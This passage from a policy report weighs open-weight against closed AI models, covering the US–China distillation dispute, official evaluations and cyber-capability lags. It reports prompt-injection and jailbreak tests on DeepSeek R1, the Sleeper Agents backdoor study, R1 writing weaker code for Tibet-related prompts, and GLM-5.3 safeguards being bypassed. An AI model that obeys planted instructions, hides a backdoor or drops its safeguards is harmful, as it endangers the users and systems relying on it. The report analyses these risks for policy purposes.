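China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusations on 27 July. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), the ministry said they lacked evidence and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. It also pointed to the very short interval between American and Chinese releases. That timing somewhat weakens the White House's claim that Moonshot copied Fable. Fable 5 had been public for only 37 days when Moonshot announced K3, and Anthropic had suspended it for about three weeks that summer. But a developer can fine-tune a model in that time, and earlier Claude models had been available for much longer.

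Some Americans with no reason to favor Moonshot also doubt that distillation explains K3's performance. Dean Ball of OpenAI wrote that it could not "be explained away by distillation", and Nathan Lambert thinks the method is becoming less important, as Uren reports. Distillation probably helped some Chinese developers with reasoning and agent work, but nobody has published a reliable estimate of how many months it saved them.

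Anthropic's new defences may provide a test of whether open models depend on distillation. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) reported early evidence that the defences had reduced the data distillers obtained by 90% to 99%. New accounts can no longer edit a conversation's history to extract reasoning, a classifier blocks suspicious requests, and repeated attempts cost more. If distillation has been essential, open models should fall further behind during 2027. K3.1 Pro appeared too soon afterwards to be a fair test, because Moonshot could have collected its data earlier. Developers may also turn to other closed models with weaker defences. Even a 90% cut in 200 million exchanges would leave 20 million, more than Anthropic had reported in February.

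### The American debate after Kimi K3

Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to release the weights on 27 July. The model beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in blind tests of front-end coding (building the visible part of a website or app), according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). US companies were already moving to cheaper Chinese models, and American officials feared the competition and the models' possible use in cyberattacks.

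In June, a US interagency panel had already approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive certain American technology. The administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, as Stan (2026) reported in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*. A listing would mainly restrict what Americans can supply to DeepSeek. It would deter businesses from dealing with the company, but could not easily stop someone from downloading its weights from another site.

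After K3's launch, officials discussed limiting government purchases and issuing cybersecurity warnings that would discourage business use without a full ban, according to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026). On 21 July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions if Chinese developers were found to have stolen American intellectual property, according to SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (2026). The next day Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of large-scale covert distillation. He also suggested that it had evaded export controls on Nvidia chips, and the Commerce Department was investigating Chinese companies' use of such chips, according to TechCentral.ie's *US v China*. Nvidia's chief executive disputed the White House's account, according to Stan's *White House* (2026).

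Kratsios nevertheless defended ordinary distillation and open-weight models. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) suggested this distinction could let the government punish particular Chinese companies without restricting open models in general. On 23 July, the British and American testing institutes reported that K3's cyber capabilities were significantly weaker than other frontier models', which weakened the case for treating it as an emergency.

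Nvidia, Microsoft and many other companies published an open letter dated 24 July, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They argued that open weights lower costs, keep customers from being locked in to one supplier and let defenders study dangerous capabilities. They admitted that nobody can recall a released model, but asked the government to avoid premature restrictions and to give start-ups and researchers more computing power. The letter does not mention China, so companies could sign it without defending Moonshot. RedMonk counted 235 signatories by the end of the week, including OpenAI and Google, which joined a day late, but not Anthropic. Many signatories sell chips, hosting or products built on open models and would have lost money from a ban.

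Others disagreed about what should replace a ban. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposed the same safety tests for every model, whatever its origin. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* argued for combining tests with restrictions on Chinese models. Brookings compared a ban to American tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which it blamed for higher prices and less innovation in the United States. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* pointed out that a ban would be very hard to enforce once people had downloaded the weights.

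By mid-October the government had not banned the models or put their developers on the Entity List in response to the distillation charges, according to Zhou. Officials have not said which objection was decisive. David Sacks, who advises the president on technology, suggested that companies' own defences against distillation could reduce the need for government action.

### Laws and bills

The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged open-weight models because they might become global standards, and left the choice between open and closed release to developers. It recommended better access to computing power for start-ups and academics. It also directed CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, to test Chinese models for censorship and agreement with Communist Party positions.

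Two proposals before Congress in October 2026 would restrict the government's use of Chinese models. The China FIREWALL Act would bar federal agencies from using Chinese models or software built on them, with exceptions for law enforcement, national security and security research. Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill would bar the Defense Department from using models from ten named Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot. Zhou expects such rules to discourage contractors and regulated companies from using these models too.

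The defence bill also covers models substantially derived from a restricted one by fine-tuning, distillation, quantization or merging. That would include an American company's adapted copy of Qwen and Perplexity's R1 1776, even though Perplexity made R1 1776 to remove Chinese censorship. A contractor would therefore need to know what every model in its products was derived from, and developers do not always disclose this.

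The European Union's AI Act does not forbid publishing weights. It exempts developers of free and open-source models from supplying some technical documentation, though they still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data. They lose the exemption if the model poses a systemic risk, which the Act presumes for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Llama 3.1 405B exceeds that threshold, but DeepSeek V3 does not. The European Commission's guidelines also deny the exemption to models whose licences limit the number of users or require separate commercial agreements. R1's MIT licence qualifies for the exemption, but the licences for K3 and Muse Spark Open probably do not.

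### Official tests of Chinese models

In September 2025, CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek, which compared R1, an updated R1 and V3.1 with four American models on 19 benchmarks. CAISI ran downloaded copies of the DeepSeek models itself. The American models did better on almost every benchmark, with the largest leads in software engineering and cyber tasks. CAISI also found that OpenAI's GPT-5-mini cost 35% less on average than V3.1 for similar performance, so an open-weight model is not always the cheapest choice.

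The gaps were wider in the security tests. CAISI gave agents ordinary tasks and planted malicious instructions in the material they had to read, such as an order to send out the user's password. Agents based on the updated R1 were on average twelve times as likely to follow these instructions as agents based on the American frontier models. When testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, the updated R1 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, and the American models with 8%. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

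CAISI belongs to a government that wants American models to win, but its tests were specific enough for others to attempt similar ones. The results apply to models from 2025. CAISI later evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking and found heavy censorship in Chinese and much less in English, Spanish and Arabic, so a test in one language may miss most of the problem. In 2026, CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and found it about eight months behind the frontier.

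Estimates for cyber capabilities are less settled. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May 2026 that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, Axios reported. Britain's AI Security Institute put leading open-weight models from April four to seven months behind, according to Uren.

### Which risks remain on the user's own machine

| Risk | Developer's hosted service | Copy on the user's own machine |
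|---|---|---|
| Prompts reach the developer | Yes | No, unless connected software sends them |
| Developer raises the price or ends access | Yes | No |
| Censored or slanted answers | Yes, from the weights and any added filters | Yes, from the weights, though the user can retrain the model |
| Agent obeys malicious instructions in a document | Yes | Yes, though the user can restrict what the agent may do |
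| Hidden behaviour from training | Yes | Yes |

Running R1 locally avoids sending data to China, but it does not change what DeepSeek trained the model to do. In 2025, the security company CrowdStrike tested a downloaded copy of R1 and found that it wrote code with serious security flaws 19% of the time when prompts contained no politically sensitive words. When CrowdStrike said that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the figure rose to 27.2%. CrowdStrike thought this was more likely a side effect of training the model to follow Chinese rules than deliberate sabotage.

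A deliberate trap would be harder to find. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and other organisations trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. None of the official evaluations described here found such a trap in a Chinese model, but testers who do not know the trigger could easily miss one, as they could in an American model. A hidden trigger poses little risk to a hospital that uses a model to draft letters for a doctor to check, but much more to a company that lets an agent change its software without review.

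### What a halt would take away

If developers stopped releasing weights, existing copies would still work. Hosts could keep renting out the models they already have, and competition among them would keep holding down prices for any work those models can do. Users would miss out on the better skills, newer knowledge and corrected faults of later models.

A partial halt in releases is more likely than a complete one, because developers have different reasons for publishing weights. On 3 December 2026 the best American open-weight model was about twelve weeks further behind the frontier than the best Chinese one. If Chinese releases had ended before K3, users who wanted the newest open-weight model would have been set back by those twelve weeks. The setback would probably grow, since many American developers build on Chinese models and would have fewer to start from.

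How fast a copy that someone already holds falls behind closed models depends on the task. By Mozilla's figures, when closed models can handle 12-hour tasks, open-weight models can handle tasks of about 6.9 hours. The table shows how that gap would grow if all open releases stopped at that point, existing copies did not improve, and closed models kept improving at the same pace.

| Time since the halt | Closed models | Held copy | Held copy as a share |
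|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 hours | 6.9 hours | 57% |
| 6 months | 26 hours | 6.9 hours | 27% |
| 1 year | 54 hours | 6.9 hours | 13% |
| 2 years | 247 hours | 6.9 hours | 3% |

By this measure, a held copy of a model loses half its relative value every five and a half months. Progress may not continue at that rate for two years, but Amazon's tests show that frontier models can improve quickly at long or unfamiliar work, though they have hardly improved at some professional tasks. The previous generation of closed models in these tests consists of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, both on sale by July 2026.

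| Test | Best previous closed model | Best open-weight model in December | Best current closed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA, professional work | 86.5 | 89.0 | 90.8 |
| DeepSWE, software engineering | 69.2 | 77.9 | 75.2 |
| AI SWE, Amazon's private software tasks | 55.3 | 65.4 | 85.3 |
| Terminal-Bench Science | 9.0 | 35.7 | 70.2 |
| Ultra Long Horizon, private long tasks | 7.3 | 20.5 | 72.6 |

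Someone using an open-weight model for the work in the first two rows would have lost little by not having access to the latest generation of closed models. But on the longest tasks, the best current closed model succeeds more than three times as often as the best open-weight one.

Keeping a copy of a model also saves less money over time, because equivalent models get cheaper to rent. At the slower of the two price declines estimated earlier, about threefold a year, a copy that replaces $900,000 of rented tokens now would replace $300,000 a year later and $100,000 after two years. A hospital that keeps its copy for privacy loses much less, because a lower rental price does not make it safer to send patients' records to an outside provider.

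## Misuse of released weights and the case for restricting access

Meta can't take back a downloaded copy of Llama, monitor its use or stop anyone from changing it, whether the copy belongs to a hospital or a criminal. Anyone with a model's weights can also remove its safeguards, such as its training to refuse harmful requests, and developers have no reliable way to prevent this. Researchers have argued since at least 2023 about whether some models are too dangerous to publish. The question became more urgent in August 2026, when the Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that can find flaws in software and turn some of them into working attacks.

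### The case for holding some models back

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) made an early case for restriction in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*. They accepted that open release had done more good than harm until then, but were concerned that future models might help people make biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure.

Supporters of openness often point to ordinary software, where publishing the code lets outsiders find flaws and maintainers fix them. Seger and colleagues thought this would work less well for AI. Flaws in a model take a lot of time and money to study, often have no simple fix, and carry over into products built on it. The developer can publish a corrected version, but someone who wants to misuse the model will keep the old one.

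The paper recommended that developers keep the most dangerous models closed "at least initially", and said they could release them once society had better defences. Before deciding, developers should test both the model as released and what others could turn it into. The economist Anton Korinek, a co-author, warned a year later that one or two firms might come to dominate the market for models, so some supporters of restriction also take concentration seriously.

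### What a release adds to what attackers already have

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues replied in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that critics of open release were often measuring the wrong thing. A model may be able to help a criminal who could get the same help from a search engine, existing software or a closed model. They proposed judging a release by its marginal risk:

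marginal risk = expected harm if the weights are public − expected harm if they are not

Suppose criminals would break into 30 hospitals a year using closed models and older tools, and 45 if they also had a new open-weight model. The release adds 15 break-ins, not 45. If hospitals could prevent 10 of those 15 by using the same model to find their own weaknesses, the release adds only 5.

To estimate an open model's marginal risk, an analyst has to identify the threat, establish what risks and defences exist without the model, find evidence of what the model adds, and consider how easily people could defend against the added risk. Kapoor and colleagues looked at research on seven kinds of misuse, including phishing, cyberattacks and biological weapons, and found too little evidence to say how much risk open models added. That weakened the case for restricting the models of the time, but it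 did not show that the added risk was small.

Some later evidence supports their approach. Militants from Boko Haram in Nigeria have used mostly closed AI to plan attacks, according to a New York Times report cited in *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (Semafor, 2026). Keeping weights secret evidently does not prevent all misuse. *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (Axios, June 2026) pointed out that researchers could already find many of the same software flaws without Mythos, the version of Anthropic's strongest model that the company offers only to vetted organisations.

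Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that open weights matter because they give criminals privacy. Most criminal groups are not held back by any single task, but an agent running on their own machines could help with many tasks without a supplier watching. A closed developer can at least look for suspicious use and shut down accounts.

### How far behind open-weight models are in cyberattacks

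The best open-weight models trail closed ones by about four to seven months in cyber capabilities, somewhat longer than most estimates of their general lag. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute in July 2026, used two kinds of test.

In one AISI test, models had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which ranged from novice level to work that requires ten years' experience. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. The other test simulates a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 computers, and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI gives this result less weight because it had fewer tests of this kind. The simulated network also had no staff or security software defending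 it, so success there does not mean a model could break into a well-defended company.

When British and American testers tried Kimi K3 on the same network in July, it reached step 17 on average, according to NIST, the US standards agency that includes CAISI. GLM-5.2 had reached step 11, and the strongest American models reached 28.5. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that K3 never achieved the most serious type of break-in on 41 other tasks, while the best closed models, with their safeguards off, achieved it on 20 on average.

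GLM-5.3 narrowed the gap weeks later. Baptista and Chen of Reuters reported Z.ai's own comparison with Mythos 5:

| Test | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and confirming flaws | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| Turning flaws into working attacks | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| Attack-development tasks completed in two hours | 105 | 181 |
| Attack-development tasks completed in six hours | 130 | 247 |

By these figures, GLM-5.3 was as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws but much worse at exploiting them. With four more hours, it completed only 25 more tasks, compared with 66 for Mythos 5. In separate tests by the security firm Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once. That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

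In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* scored GLM-5.3 on Epoch AI's Cyber ECI, an index of cyber ability. Closed models had reached the same score six to seven months earlier. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that K3.1 Pro, whose weights were released in November, matched Mythos 5, a closed model from June, on three new simulated networks.

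| Measurement | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, short tasks, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated network, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Barry, Cyber ECI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, new simulated networks, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 5 months |

AISI had measured lags of six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. The gap has narrowed since then, though AISI thinks it held broadly steady between July and December 2026. Test difficulty may explain some of the variation. Epoch AI found that some early cyber benchmarks hid a large difference between two closed models because both scored close to the maximum. Easy tests could also make open-weight models look closer to the frontier than they are.

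Attackers also care about cost. At the developers' advertised prices in July, a long attempt at the simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. V4 Pro did not get as far, but an attacker could make 71 attempts with it for the price of one with Opus.

### Evidence on biology

The cyber results provide little evidence about biology, and AISI warns against applying them to other fields. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the American models in its comparison, but this does not show that GLM-5.2's answers would help someone make a weapon.

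Tests of marginal risk have given mildly reassuring results, mostly for older models. In a RAND study from January 2024, teams planned a biological attack, some with only the internet and others with a language model as well. Experts found no significant difference in how workable the plans were. Before releasing gpt-oss in 2025, OpenAI tried to make it as dangerous as possible. That version was still less capable than OpenAI's closed o3, and in biology it was at most slightly ahead of existing open-weight models. Neither study covers models as strong as those of late 2026.

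A lag of a few months would also be less useful in biology. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers in a day, whereas developing, testing and distributing a vaccine takes far longer. But making a biological weapon requires materials and laboratory skills that a model cannot supply, so higher test scores may add less danger in biology than in computing.

### Can defenders act within half a year?

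AISI describes the lag as preparation time, because defenders can use the strongest closed models before attackers have similar models without safeguards. Anthropic tried this in April 2026 with Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early access to Mythos Preview. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), reports that these organisations found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. Less than five months after the early access began, Z.ai published GLM-5.3, which has broadly similar abilities to Mythos Preview.

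Finding a flaw protects nobody until users install the correction:

time to spare = lag − (wait for access + time to fix the flaw + time for the fix to reach users)

The table uses invented but plausible figures, in days, and a lag of 150 days.

| Defender | Wait for access | Time to fix | Time to reach users | Time to spare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser maker with early access | 0 | 30 | 7 | 113 |
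| Small software project admitted later | 90 | 45 | 60 | −45 |
| Hospital waiting for updates to old equipment | 60 | 60 | 365 | −335 |

The organisations that most need extra time are often the least able to use it, and a defence helps only those that can install it. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that a defence that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic of open release, calls that overstated because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week but a hospital cannot.

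Even browser makers had less time than the table suggests. Mozilla publishes the code for many security fixes before it sends the updated Firefox to users, and an attacker can study that code to learn what was wrong. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 the information available when each of six Firefox versions came out. The model produced a working attack on all six, each within 48 hours and for about $1,000 in computing. Most of a budget of more than $100,000 had already gone to building the test environment and other preliminary work. Similar attempts on Google's Chrome failed.

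Early access can help attackers as well as defenders, because attackers can use public fixes to locate the flaws they correct. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until users can install them. Firefox and Chrome now update every week, but GLM-5.3 needed less than a week.

Real-world damage is harder to measure. In early October, Lambert wrote that there was little public evidence of change more than a month after GLM-5.3's release, and that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had leaked in April. A wave of serious software flaws and reported hacks, which some called "Black October", followed later that month. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his view but admitted to being nervous about it. More reported flaws could mean that attackers are doing more harm or that defenders are looking harder. Counting hacks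 is also inconclusive, since victims often cannot tell which model an attacker used.

### The danger of leaving the strongest models to a few

If only vetted organisations may use the strongest models, someone has to decide who qualifies. Anthropic decides this for Mythos, and Reuters describes Project Glasswing as a consortium of Western companies. Z.ai argued that a few closed suppliers should not control advanced security tools, and that small security teams and volunteers who maintain free software also need them. Z.ai has a commercial interest in this argument, but Hugging Face had already needed GLM-5.2 in July, when closed suppliers' filters blocked its investigation of a break-in.

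Restricting access also gives governments more power. When Anthropic suspended Mythos 5 in June under US export-control guidance, any foreign bank or hospital that relied on it for security would have lost access. Restriction is also less effective against a hostile state, which may be able to train or steal a model, than against a small criminal group.

One cautious company also cannot restrict a capability for long. Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos did not prevent Z.ai from publishing a model with similar skills. A lasting restriction would require the governments of every country with a leading developer to agree on it and enforce it, which would give those governments great influence over who can use AI. But The Next Web reports that a voluntary White House scheme for reviewing cyber risks covers certain closed models and apparently not open ones.

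Seger and colleagues proposed democratic oversight of developers' decisions as another way to spread control over AI. Oversight might stop a company from abusing its position, but it would not give customers a model to run if the company closed their accounts.

### Delay, thresholds and supervised access

Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards. Gabriel Wagner of the consultancy Concordia AI told Reuters that he knew of no Chinese developer that had publicly given safety as a reason for delay before. Such a short wait makes little difference to users. By Mozilla's figures, two more weeks of lag would raise closed models' advantage in task length from 1.74 times to 1.85, while six more months would raise it to 3.7. A delay long enough to help hospitals would therefore make open-weight models much weaker competitors for difficult work,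 though customers would still get a copy they could keep.

The extra safeguards appear to have achieved little. Fasano and colleagues got around them in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, while the same simple techniques failed against Claude. Anthropic, which makes Claude, competes with Z.ai, but Ament and colleagues also met no refusals while building their Firefox attacks, even from Z.ai's own service, though they had described the work as a security exercise.

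A developer could instead publish only models below a set level of danger, roughly as OpenAI did when it tested gpt-oss. Hospitals drafting letters and companies sorting messages could still choose their supplier, and only the most dangerous abilities would stay closed. But these abilities overlap with commercially valuable ones. GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and Z.ai writes on the *GLM-5.3* download page that cyber skill "developed faster than we expected" as the company extended the training that follows the base model. A limit on hacking ability could therefore also block the best open-weight models for programming, where closed developers earn much of their money.

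The right threshold also depends on what others have already published. Once GLM-5.3 is available, withholding a weaker model prevents little additional harm. If every developer judges marginal risk this way, the least cautious one sets the threshold for all of them.

Biological risks may allow a more selective approach than restricting access to weights. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text about dangerous biology from a model's training data. The model still lacked this knowledge after considerable efforts to train it on the subject, and its other abilities hardly suffered. However, it could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt. If the method works for larger models, developers could publish weights without restricting who uses them. The method is less promising for preventing cyberattacks, because much of the necessary knowledge is ordinary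 programming.

Supervised access lets approved researchers study a closed model more deeply than ordinary customers can, without receiving a copy. It helps outsiders check a developer's safety claims, and Seger and colleagues recommend it for that purpose. But it does the least to reduce concentration, since the developer can refuse an application or withdraw access later. A public body could decide who gets access instead, but the model would still run on the developer's computers.
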